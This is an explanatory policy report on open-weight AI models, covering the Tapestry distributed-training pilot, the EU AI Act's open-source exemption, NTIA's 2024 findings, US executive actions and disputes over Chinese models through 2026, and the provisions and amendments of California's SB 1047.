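Tapestry completed its first milestone on 1 September 2026. Four sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. The sites were BharatGen (a publicly funded Indian programme), Monash University in Australia, and one site each in Sydney and Virginia. The basic mechanism worked across borders, and when a connection failed, the remaining sites kept training with the latest update they had.

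When the sites merged their weights half as often over the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. But infrequent merging is what makes this kind of training practical over ordinary connections, so the designers have to balance quality against communication. The launch material had been more optimistic, citing research in which distributed training matched the usual method.

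Unequal hardware caused another problem. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. It therefore learned little from Australia, although the consortium exists so that members can learn from one another. The hardware gap could be much larger between a national supercomputing centre and a small university.

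The team's least encouraging finding was that continuing to train a model on text from a particular culture changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (jneums, 2026), an earlier contribution to the project, shows how such a test works. In June, jneums trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as law, religion and family, and another, for comparison, on Arabic articles about neutral subjects such as weather and mathematics. Both copies then answered questions based on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs.

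The culturally relevant articles moved the model's answers towards those of Egyptians by 0.039, on a scale of secular values where Egypt scores −0.72 and Sweden 0.80. This was just short of the 0.05 pass mark set in advance. The effect was probably more than chance, because the difference between the culturally relevant and neutral articles was about three times the expected variation between samples of text. But it disappeared in a version of the model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, which is the kind most people use. A much larger collection of text might do better, but so far there is little evidence that local data will give each country a model with its own values.

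The Alliance deserves credit for publishing these failures. The plan for the second milestone, scheduled for September to November 2026, was to involve more sites, look for ways to change behaviour as well as survey answers, and write rules for handling data. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA (the mobile phone industry's association) were to join at that stage.

### LeCun's part, and the distance still to go

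LeCun's role is to guide the scientific direction, and the idea is close to the Wikipedia-like open platforms he called for in 2023. In Paris he compared AI to other infrastructure, which he thinks tends to become open over time, and presented joint training as one possible way to make AI open. He also sits on the charity's board, which gives him a more direct position in the Alliance than he had as a Meta employee who signed Mozilla's statement.

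The project is still very small compared with its goal of building a model system "more performant than any other". Its reference document estimates that training a leading model by conventional means requires a budget of $200 million or more, twice the Alliance's fundraising target for all its work in 2026. The organisers hoped to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to see governments and companies using early versions in the first half of 2027. They don't expect to attempt a model on the scale of the leading ones before the summer of 2027, and then only if they have enough money, data and computing power.

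## What happened to open models in the EU AI Act and in US federal policy?

Neither the European Union nor the US federal government has banned developers from publishing model weights. The EU's AI Act exempts some open models from part of its rules, and American officials decided in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions. Both coalitions wanted results like these, but that does not show that their lobbying caused them.

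Officials adopting a coalition's wording, or a proposal nobody else was making, would suggest that the coalition influenced them. So would citing the coalition when they explain their decision. They should also have changed course after the coalition spoke, not before, and no other explanation, such as rivalry with China or pressure from one well-connected company, should account for the result equally well. That last condition is the hardest to meet, because many people wanted the same thing for different reasons.

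### The dispute in Brussels

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices and put strict duties on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, but it did not address foundation models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the following June the European Parliament adopted a version that would have required anyone who developed a foundation model to test it, reduce foreseeable risks and document their work.

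The Parliament's version of the AI Act already exempted free and open-source components unless they were built into a high-risk product, but it expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and two other organisations asked EU policymakers for lighter duties on open developers. People from several of these groups later signed Mozilla's Joint Statement, which came out three months after that request.

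The Parliament then had to agree a text with the national governments. By October negotiators were moving towards two tiers of rules, with the heaviest duties on the most capable models. In November France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. They argued that the risks lay in the applications of AI rather than in the technology itself. IBM and Andrew Ng made the same argument in Washington.

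### France and Mistral

France had a company to protect: Mistral, which was founded in Paris that spring and had published the weights of its first model in September. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it. He warned publicly that the Act could kill the company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in November that the Act had started as a product-safety law and should go back to regulating products. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister in 2023, publicly defended the French position.

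All three men had signed the Joint Statement on 31 October, and the French opposition hardened within about two weeks. Other factors explain this better than the statement does, although the timing suggests it could have encouraged them. O had helped to organise a letter from European companies against the Parliament's version in June, so he had made up his mind long before Mozilla published the statement. The Joint Statement does not mention the AI Act or propose anything a negotiator could have copied into a law. Mistral could reach the French government directly and didn't need an open letter. Germany also had a national company, Aleph Alpha, developing its own models.

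The signatures probably reflect what these men already thought. Mark Surman, who organised the statement, did not share the French view that only applications needed binding rules.

The last round of talks on the EU AI Act began on 6 December 2023 and ended with a deal late on 8 December. IBM and Meta had launched the AI Alliance on 5 December, too late to shape an argument that had been going on for months.

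France got only part of what it had asked for. The deal kept binding duties for all foundation models and added heavier ones for the most capable. President Macron complained a few days later that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. But no model Mistral had released came close to the compute threshold for the heavier duties, and open-source models below that threshold got a partial exemption.

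### What the AI Act requires of open models

The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order and about 12 times the computation used to train the largest Llama 2 model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not.

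| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
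| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft or attack | No | No | Yes |

The exemption covers paperwork because, according to the Act's preamble, a developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and instructions for use has already given outsiders much of what the documents would contain. Publishing weights doesn't reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright remain. The preamble also mentions the value of open software for research and economic growth, but it does not claim that openness makes AI safer, which was the Joint Statement's central argument.

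To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it, and must not charge for it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require special permission from companies with very large numbers of users. Meta's Llama licences require any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. An open-weight model can therefore fall outside the exemption.

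In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly four times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Act allows a developer to publish such a model, but its duties are harder to carry out afterwards, since Meta may never hear of a serious incident involving a private copy.

The guidelines also make someone who fine-tunes an open model responsible for the changes if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Few hobbyists or small companies use close to that much.

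These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the Commission power to fine developers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply. IBM, which founded the AI Alliance with Meta, signed the code, as did Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

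The evidence that either coalition influenced the EU AI Act is weak. Its exemption for open models grew out of a provision that Parliament adopted before the Joint Statement appeared, and legislators cited neither coalition in their reasons for it. There is a much stronger case that Mistral and the governments of France, Germany and Italy changed the final text.

### Washington asks for evidence

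The American inquiry is easier to judge because both coalitions made submissions to it and the officials published their reasons. Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on communications policy, ran the consultation. It could recommend restrictions but not impose them.

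In February 2024 NTIA published a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It asked how many organisations must have a model's weights before the weights count as widely available, and suggested 10,000 or a million as possible answers. It also asked how long an open model usually takes to match a closed one, and how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and of other software.

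The request shows that NTIA was open to the coalitions' case before the submissions came in. Officials wrote that open models could help small businesses, researchers and "underfunded entrepreneurs", and that concentrating access in a few organisations might hold back innovation. They also listed dangers, including disinformation and fake sexual images. Their sources for the benefits of openness included the paper by Seger and colleagues, which acknowledged those benefits but argued against releasing some future models.

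### The Mozilla letter and the Alliance's submission

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent a letter with nearly 50 signatories to Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, shortly before the 27 March deadline. The signatories included science-policy institutes, campaigners against housing discrimination and prominent computer scientists, according to Mozilla. Mozilla had also organised the Joint Statement, but this was a different group and it made much more specific requests.

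The signatories argued that open models benefit competition, research, civil rights and security. They asked the department to judge open models by their marginal risk, and pointed to research from Stanford and Princeton that had found little evidence of such risk. They wanted policy to focus on how people deploy AI, not on the publication of models. They also asked the government to promote openness and to include agencies besides the national security ones in its decisions.

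Mozilla was less diplomatic in its own announcement of the letter. It accused leading AI companies of citing misuse as cover for "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight", but the announcement offered no evidence about their motives. Mozilla's separate submission to NTIA discussed the components of a model that a developer can open or close, which was also the subject of the first Columbia Convening.

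The AI Alliance also responded, announcing in *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment* that it had drafted a submission. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the Alliance's main recommendation was independent research on reliable ways to assess marginal risk, with regulation based on the results. This was a moderate request, since it left open the possibility that research would justify a rule. MLCommons, whose executive later joined the board of the Alliance's charity, told NTIA that open weights and data would help everyone see exactly what a safety benchmark measures.

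Other submissions were more cautious about openness. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, argued that open weights differ from open-source software in important ways and bring only some of its benefits. Withers also suggested that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the delay before open models caught up with closed ones, which would give defenders more time to prepare. There is no clear sign so far that the delay has lengthened, and the gap the AI Security Institute measured in hacking ability has narrowed since 2025.

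NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. In its report, the agency cited some experts' warning that people could share open weights without a trace, which might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, especially once models became better at helping with laboratory work.

### Why NTIA recommended no restrictions "at this time"

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published at the end of July 2024, set three conditions for counting a risk or benefit of open models as marginal. The amount of risk or benefit had to differ from that of closed models of the same kind, and from that of other technologies such as search engines and smaller AI models. If the question was whether to restrict a future release, that release also had to add risk or benefit beyond that of the open models already in circulation.

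The third condition is practical because a government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a restriction works best on models that nobody has published yet. But small increases in risk can add up unnoticed under this condition. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to release another one.

On biological and chemical weapons, NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people more than information on the internet did. A would-be attacker also needed materials, equipment and laboratory skill. On hacking, NTIA concluded that the added risk was uncertain and probably varied with the kind of attack and the attacker's skill. It noted that Llama 2 might have helped criminals obtain employees' passwords, and that open weights made it easier to remove safeguards or train a model for attacks. But powerful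 hacking tools were already free online, and attackers might not bother to replace methods that worked.

It also gave weight to benefits that closed models could not easily match, such as independent safety research and looking for intrusions without sending data to another company.

The officials acknowledged gaps in what they knew. Many capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, which put them outside the definition in Biden's order and so outside the inquiry. Most research covered models already on the market and provided little information about future ones. NTIA admitted that, unless research and monitoring improved, it might not have strong enough evidence to justify a restriction until after somebody had released the dangerous model. This is the main weakness of waiting for evidence, and Anderljung and colleagues had based their case for acting early on it.

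NTIA therefore concluded that the evidence was too thin to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. According to its *FACT SHEET* (2024), the recommendation against restrictions applied to "currently available systems".

Instead of restrictions, NTIA proposed a programme of monitoring:

1. The government would collect evidence. It would encourage standards, support research on specific models, and require audits and disclosures where appropriate, from closed developers as well as open ones. It would also decide in advance which indicators and thresholds should cause concern.
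2. It would evaluate that evidence, partly by measuring how long open models take to match closed ones, and would keep enough experts on its staff to do so.
3. It would act if the risks grew, by restricting access to some models' weights or by other means.

The AI Alliance welcomed NTIA's report in a statement that quoted the sentence against restrictions "at this time" and the next one, about monitoring. It left out the sentence after that, in which NTIA advised "preserving the option to restrict" certain classes of weights in future. The Alliance also named models as examples of the value of openness, beginning with IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama.

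### Did the submissions change the result?

The best evidence that the coalitions influenced NTIA's report is its use of marginal risk. The letter's signatories and the Alliance had both asked for this approach, NTIA adopted it, and its officials wrote that commenters generally agreed with it. This meets two of the tests for influence, similar wording and some acknowledgement of the people who wrote in.

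But before anyone replied, NTIA had asked how open models compared with closed models and other software. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea most fully, in a paper the letter recommended. Some of them had signed the Joint Statement, so people from that coalition helped shape the debate through their research, whatever effect the statement had. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had also spoken favourably of open weights that month, and the Alliance quoted it approvingly.

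NTIA did not accept everything the coalitions wanted. The letter's signatories had urged the government to regulate applications rather than the publication of models, but NTIA kept open the option of restricting publication and was willing to consider compulsory audits. The submissions probably strengthened a view the officials already held, since nothing in the record suggests that NTIA had been planning to recommend restrictions and changed its mind.

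### The IBM and Meta campaign in Congress

Companies also lobbied Congress while NTIA wrote its report. In May 2024 Politico described a "loosely coordinated campaign" led by IBM and Meta that included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller AI start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Politico credited them with getting important lawmakers to soften their language about AI.

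This campaign was distinct from the AI Alliance, although IBM and Meta led both. The Alliance had many universities among its members, while Koch and Andreessen Horowitz were the two companies' political allies in Washington. Mozilla's position also had little in common with the campaign Politico described, since Surman had asked the Senate for binding rules on models.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, was one of the lawmakers whose tone changed. In 2023 he said that advanced AI left him "freaked out" and called for regulation. A year later he told Politico that being scared was not enough to make law, and that Congress first had to identify the specific danger it wanted to prevent. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had spent months talking with IBM and its allies, said that licensing the most capable models would be "the wrong path" and that more of his colleagues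 now doubted the danger.

The timing and the meetings make some influence plausible, but neither man credited the companies in these remarks. Lieu cited the same lack of specific evidence that NTIA found independently, and Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, may have formed his opinion without IBM. The other side also had money and access. The previous autumn, Politico had reported on AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies who worried more about catastrophic risk and whose salaries came from a network backed by a Facebook co-founder's philanthropy.

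Lieu and Obernolte led the House of Representatives' task force on AI, which reported in December 2024. It found limited evidence that the government should restrict open models, and recommended further monitoring. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence on government, the report was praised by IBM, OpenAI and an industry group founded by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because companies on both sides of the open-closed divide liked the report as a whole, it is poor evidence that the open camp had beaten the closed one.

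### From monitoring to promotion

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. The revocation ended the duty to report very large training runs and removed the presidential instruction behind NTIA's inquiry. It did not give open developers any new freedom to publish weights, because the order had never limited that.

On 23 July 2025 the White House released its AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its main subjects were innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wiley. One section encourages open-source and open-weight AI. Under the plan, developers choose between open and closed release, but the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Its measures include making computing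 easier for start-ups and academics to access and having NTIA help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

NTIA had favored permitting open models and monitoring them. The plan called for the United States to lead in them, because they could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value". Six months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best released one. Officials worried that the rest of the world would build on Chinese models if good American ones were not available.

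The companies in Politico's report had used the argument about China in 2024, so their wording did enter policy in a general sense. But DeepSeek made the argument far more persuasive than a lobbyist could. Some of the investors also had a more direct route into policymaking, since Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior White House adviser on AI. Neither the Joint Statement nor the Alliance's founding objectives had emphasized national rivalry, and both coalitions had asked for international cooperation on open technology.

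The plan did keep part of NTIA's programme by directing CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate leading Chinese models. In 2026, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models in hacking. NTIA had recommended this sort of measurement two years earlier.

### The 2026 framework exempts open models

By the spring of 2026 some closed models had become so good at hacking that the administration wanted to see them before release. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It orders officials to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold. Developers can then give the government access for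 up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences for developing, publishing or distributing models. The order doesn't mention open weights, but it defines covered models by their capabilities, so an open-weight model above the threshold could have qualified.

The framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August was narrower. It defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also includes an assurance that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption in Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). They said the policy was aimed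 at the best products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which open models did not yet match.

In 2023, LeCun feared rules that would make open models impossible to publish while a few closed companies continued operating. In August 2026, the US government asked closed developers to submit their models for review but made no requests of open developers.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the difference. It argued that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so putting both through the same checkpoint would produce paperwork without equal protection. The argument has some merit, especially for foreign developers. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting the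 government's goodwill, and that "China doesn't care about that".

The difference in lifecycles can also support the opposite conclusion. Because a developer can't withdraw published weights, a review of an open model can prevent harm only if it happens before release. An American company about to publish a very capable open-weight model could take part as easily as OpenAI. The exemption does little harm while open models stay below the threshold, but it would matter most if one crossed it.

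In 2024, NTIA advised the government to set thresholds in advance and be ready to act on them. The June order created such a threshold for hacking, but the framework then excluded open-weight models, which NTIA had been asked to study. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering whether to cover these models too.

### Who won the exemption?

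Mozilla, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and others signed their joint letter in favour of open weights in July 2026, weeks before the meeting. That timing would fit a claim by the open camp that it influenced the framework. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework borrows the letter's wording, because the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

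Nvidia is at least as likely an influence. Its staff took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argues for open models, had met President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when more organisations do. A simpler explanation is that officials saw no need to review open models that were less capable than closed ones. The meetings show that Nvidia had access, but not which of these reasons decided the matter.

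Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview given to big companies. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the rules. The complaint resembles one from 2023, when critics of licensing said that incumbents would help write rules that small developers could not influence, though this time the rules spared open models.

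### Chinese open models

Federal support for open weights has limits. In August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The greater threat to open models in the United States is now suspicion of China, which has produced most of the leading ones.

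American companies use Chinese models because the models are cheap and good enough. In October 2026 the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built one of its models on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Two Republican House committee chairmen are investigating companies' use of Chinese models.

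One response the administration has considered is putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The listing could stop American companies from dealing with Moonshot, but it could not remove copies of Kimi from those companies' servers. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions against Chinese companies found to have trained their models on the outputs of American models without permission.

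As of 20 November 2026, the government had taken none of these steps. Officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. AsiaOne called this a "name and shame" approach, meant to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, welcomed the idea and said risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own computers. Airbnb replied that it used only a few such models, all through American providers that kept its data separate.

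## Should the law regulate AI models or their uses? The dispute over California's SB 1047

Congress passed no law on the most capable AI models, and the first serious attempt at one in the United States came from California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test whether they could cause a catastrophe. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Mozilla and the AI Alliance objected to the bill. Much of the argument was about whether the law should regulate AI models themselves or only how people use them.

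### The case for regulating uses

IBM, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun all wanted the law to focus on uses, but each drew a different distinction. Under IBM's "precision regulation", a program that screens job applicants would get stricter rules than one that recommends films, even if the same model runs both. Ng separates a technology, such as the electric motor, from its applications, such as the blender. LeCun separates research from products and accepts rules only for products.

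These distinctions usually lead to the same answer, but open weights don't fit neatly into LeCun's, because a researcher who publishes a model's weights both shares a result with colleagues and gives a working tool to anyone who wants it.

All three start from the idea that a model's danger depends on the setting in which it is used. The AI Alliance later gave the example of summarising, which carries little risk when the text is a restaurant menu and much more when it describes a patient's symptoms. A hospital knows which it is doing, but the model's developer often doesn't. Hospitals, banks and employers also have regulators who already understand their work. A rule about the model itself would burden all the harmless uses to reach a few dangerous ones, and it might make developers responsible for what strangers do with their models.

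Other states had passed laws on the uses of AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Colorado required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Utah required generative AI systems to tell consumers that they were synthetic. Opponents of SB 1047 wanted California to do the same. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter from groups across the political spectrum, argued that no amendment could fix the bill's "fundamental problem" of regulating the development of models.

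### What rules on use leave out

Ng's comparison with motors depends on somebody turning the technology into a product with a purpose, as a carmaker does. But a general-purpose model can write a school essay, give medical advice or look for security flaws on the day of its release, without a company building a product from it first. If the law applies only after someone chooses a use, the person who chooses it may be an attacker.

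Such a person will ignore rules on use, as Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out in 2023. The blogger thezvi objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that regulators have "no way to enforce that on users", let alone on the AI systems themselves. Because nobody can monitor a private copy of an open-weight model, application-level regulation is weakest for open-weight models, though their advocates are the people who most often recommend it.

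Only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it, and if the weights are open, testing it after release is too late. The developer also knows the most about how it trained the model. Mark Surman of Mozilla made a similar argument in 2023, when he told the Senate not to regulate applications alone.

Advocates of open models answer that a developer can't foresee what millions of people will do with a model. In a letter to Wiener, Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an AI model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is fair for crimes in which the software contributes little. But a model that writes a working attack on a power company's computers gives a criminal a skill they lacked, which a word processor doesn't do for a kidnapper. Governments already control enriched uranium and dangerous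 pathogens before anyone has chosen a use for them, because the worst use would do so much harm. Ng could fairly reply that AI has far more good uses than uranium does.

Which approach works better depends on the harm. Rules on use suit hiring discrimination, because whether a tool discriminates depends heavily on how an employer uses it. A model's ability to guide a novice through an attack depends mostly on the model itself, so rules on models suit that risk better. A legislature can adopt both kinds of law, as the EU did. Wiener attempted the harder task of writing a law on models that covers the dangerous ones without discouraging developers from publishing the rest.

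### Which models SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation. The rules were the same for open and closed models.

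President Biden's executive order had used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June 2024 analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth as many.

The cost condition protected smaller companies as computing became cheaper. At a price of one dollar for every 10¹⁸ operations, a training run at the threshold costs

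10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸ × $1 = $100 million.

If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million and the developer has no duties. The committee acknowledged that if models of that size turned out to be dangerous after they had become cheap, only the legislature could bring them back under the law.

Wiener's original bill was broader and stricter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March 2024 version, which also covered any model likely to perform about as well on common tests as one above the threshold, whatever it cost. That version required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities, including ones that outside experts might bring out by fine-tuning. Developers who claimed they could had to certify this under penalty of perjury.

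CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible". It later pointed out that a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed, and in June it dropped the early decision and required every developer of a covered model to write a safety plan and assess the risks.

### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test whether the model, or altered versions of it, posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The public would get a copy without trade secrets or details that could endanger safety.

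Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess it, keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

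Some of these duties began before training, so the bill regulated research, which LeCun had said the law should not do. But it did so only for projects with computing costs above $100 million.

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale from criminal conduct by a model acting with little human oversight; or other harm of equal gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Mozilla and the Alliance had both asked federal officials that spring to judge open models by their marginal risk, and this exclusion applied a form of that test. However, information available only from other covered models did not count as available elsewhere, so a developer could not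 excuse a dangerous release by pointing to an earlier one.

Under the bill, developers would not need a licence. They would decide for themselves whether they had taken enough care, and a court would judge that decision if the attorney general sued. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. The state could also seek damages.

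### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener made his last major changes to the bill on 15 August. The table compares the version that the Assembly committee considered in June with the text that the legislature passed.

| Subject | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent such a risk |
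| Ability to shut down | Any covered model, and those copies that the developer controls | Only models and copies that the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuner becomes responsible | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if the cost also exceeds $10 million |
| Lying to the state about safety | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or during an imminent threat |
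| Oversight | A Frontier Model Division under a board of five | A board of nine, with no division |

The new shutdown rule dealt with the best-known objection from supporters of open models. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, had argued that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI because developers can't switch off copies on other people's machines. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found many of the attacks on the bill inaccurate but treated this one as less clear-cut. One clause of the June text limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but another applied it to "a covered model" without any limit. Under the August text, a developer that published its weights would have needed to be able to turn off only its own copies.

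The amendments also helped people who fine-tuned open models. A developer may not disclose how much fine-tuning a model received before it was published, so a later user could have crossed the limit without knowing. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that users would count only the fine-tuning they did themselves.

The exchange left supporters of strict rules with weaker enforcement. Brookings reported that Anthropic had requested this change and that it significantly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. According to Brookings, the attorney general could not sue until harm was at least imminent. But the final text applies that condition only to penalties and lists court orders separately, so the state might still have been able to seek one earlier.

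The main difficulty for open weights remained after the amendments. Developers still had to plan for what others might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. According to Brookings, removing them from the leading open models of 2024 took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. An open developer would have had to show that its model was safe enough without safeguards, which a closed developer could rely on to make a dangerous model safe enough to sell.

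If a covered model could help someone cause mass casualties, a jury might well decide that publishing its weights was careless. The bill would therefore have made the most dangerous open releases very hard to defend in court. Brookings added that ordinary negligence law might already have the same effect. If so, the bill would have changed less than either side thought.

### Would the bill have covered Llama 3.1 405B?

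Meta published Llama 3.1 405B while the legislature was considering the bill. Training had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and

(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.38,

so the model was at 38% of the threshold. SB 1047 would not have applied to it, whatever it had cost. No one would have had to answer under the bill for a modified copy either, because the rules on copies applied only to copies of covered models.

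Suppose Meta had gone on to publish a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a dollar for every 10¹⁸. The computing would have cost $120 million, and Meta would have had all the duties described above. Responsibility for a modified copy would have depended on how much work went into the changes:

- Someone strips out the safeguards for $2.50. They have no duties under the bill, though other laws still apply to anything they do with the model. Meta must have taken reasonable care against this kind of change before it published the weights.
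- A company spends $20 million on fine-tuning, which buys 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the dollar limit but below the limit on operations, so Meta remains responsible for the copy.
- A company spends $40 million, which buys 4 × 10²⁵ operations. It has passed both limits, so it becomes the developer of a new covered model and takes on the duties itself.

If Meta's carelessness led to serious harm in the first case, the company could face a penalty of up to $12 million, or $36 million for a later violation, plus any damages.

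The bill's final text treats a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it does not count the $2.50 copy as a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake. The mistake would probably not have helped Meta much, because the duty to plan for the removal of safeguards also applied to the original model.

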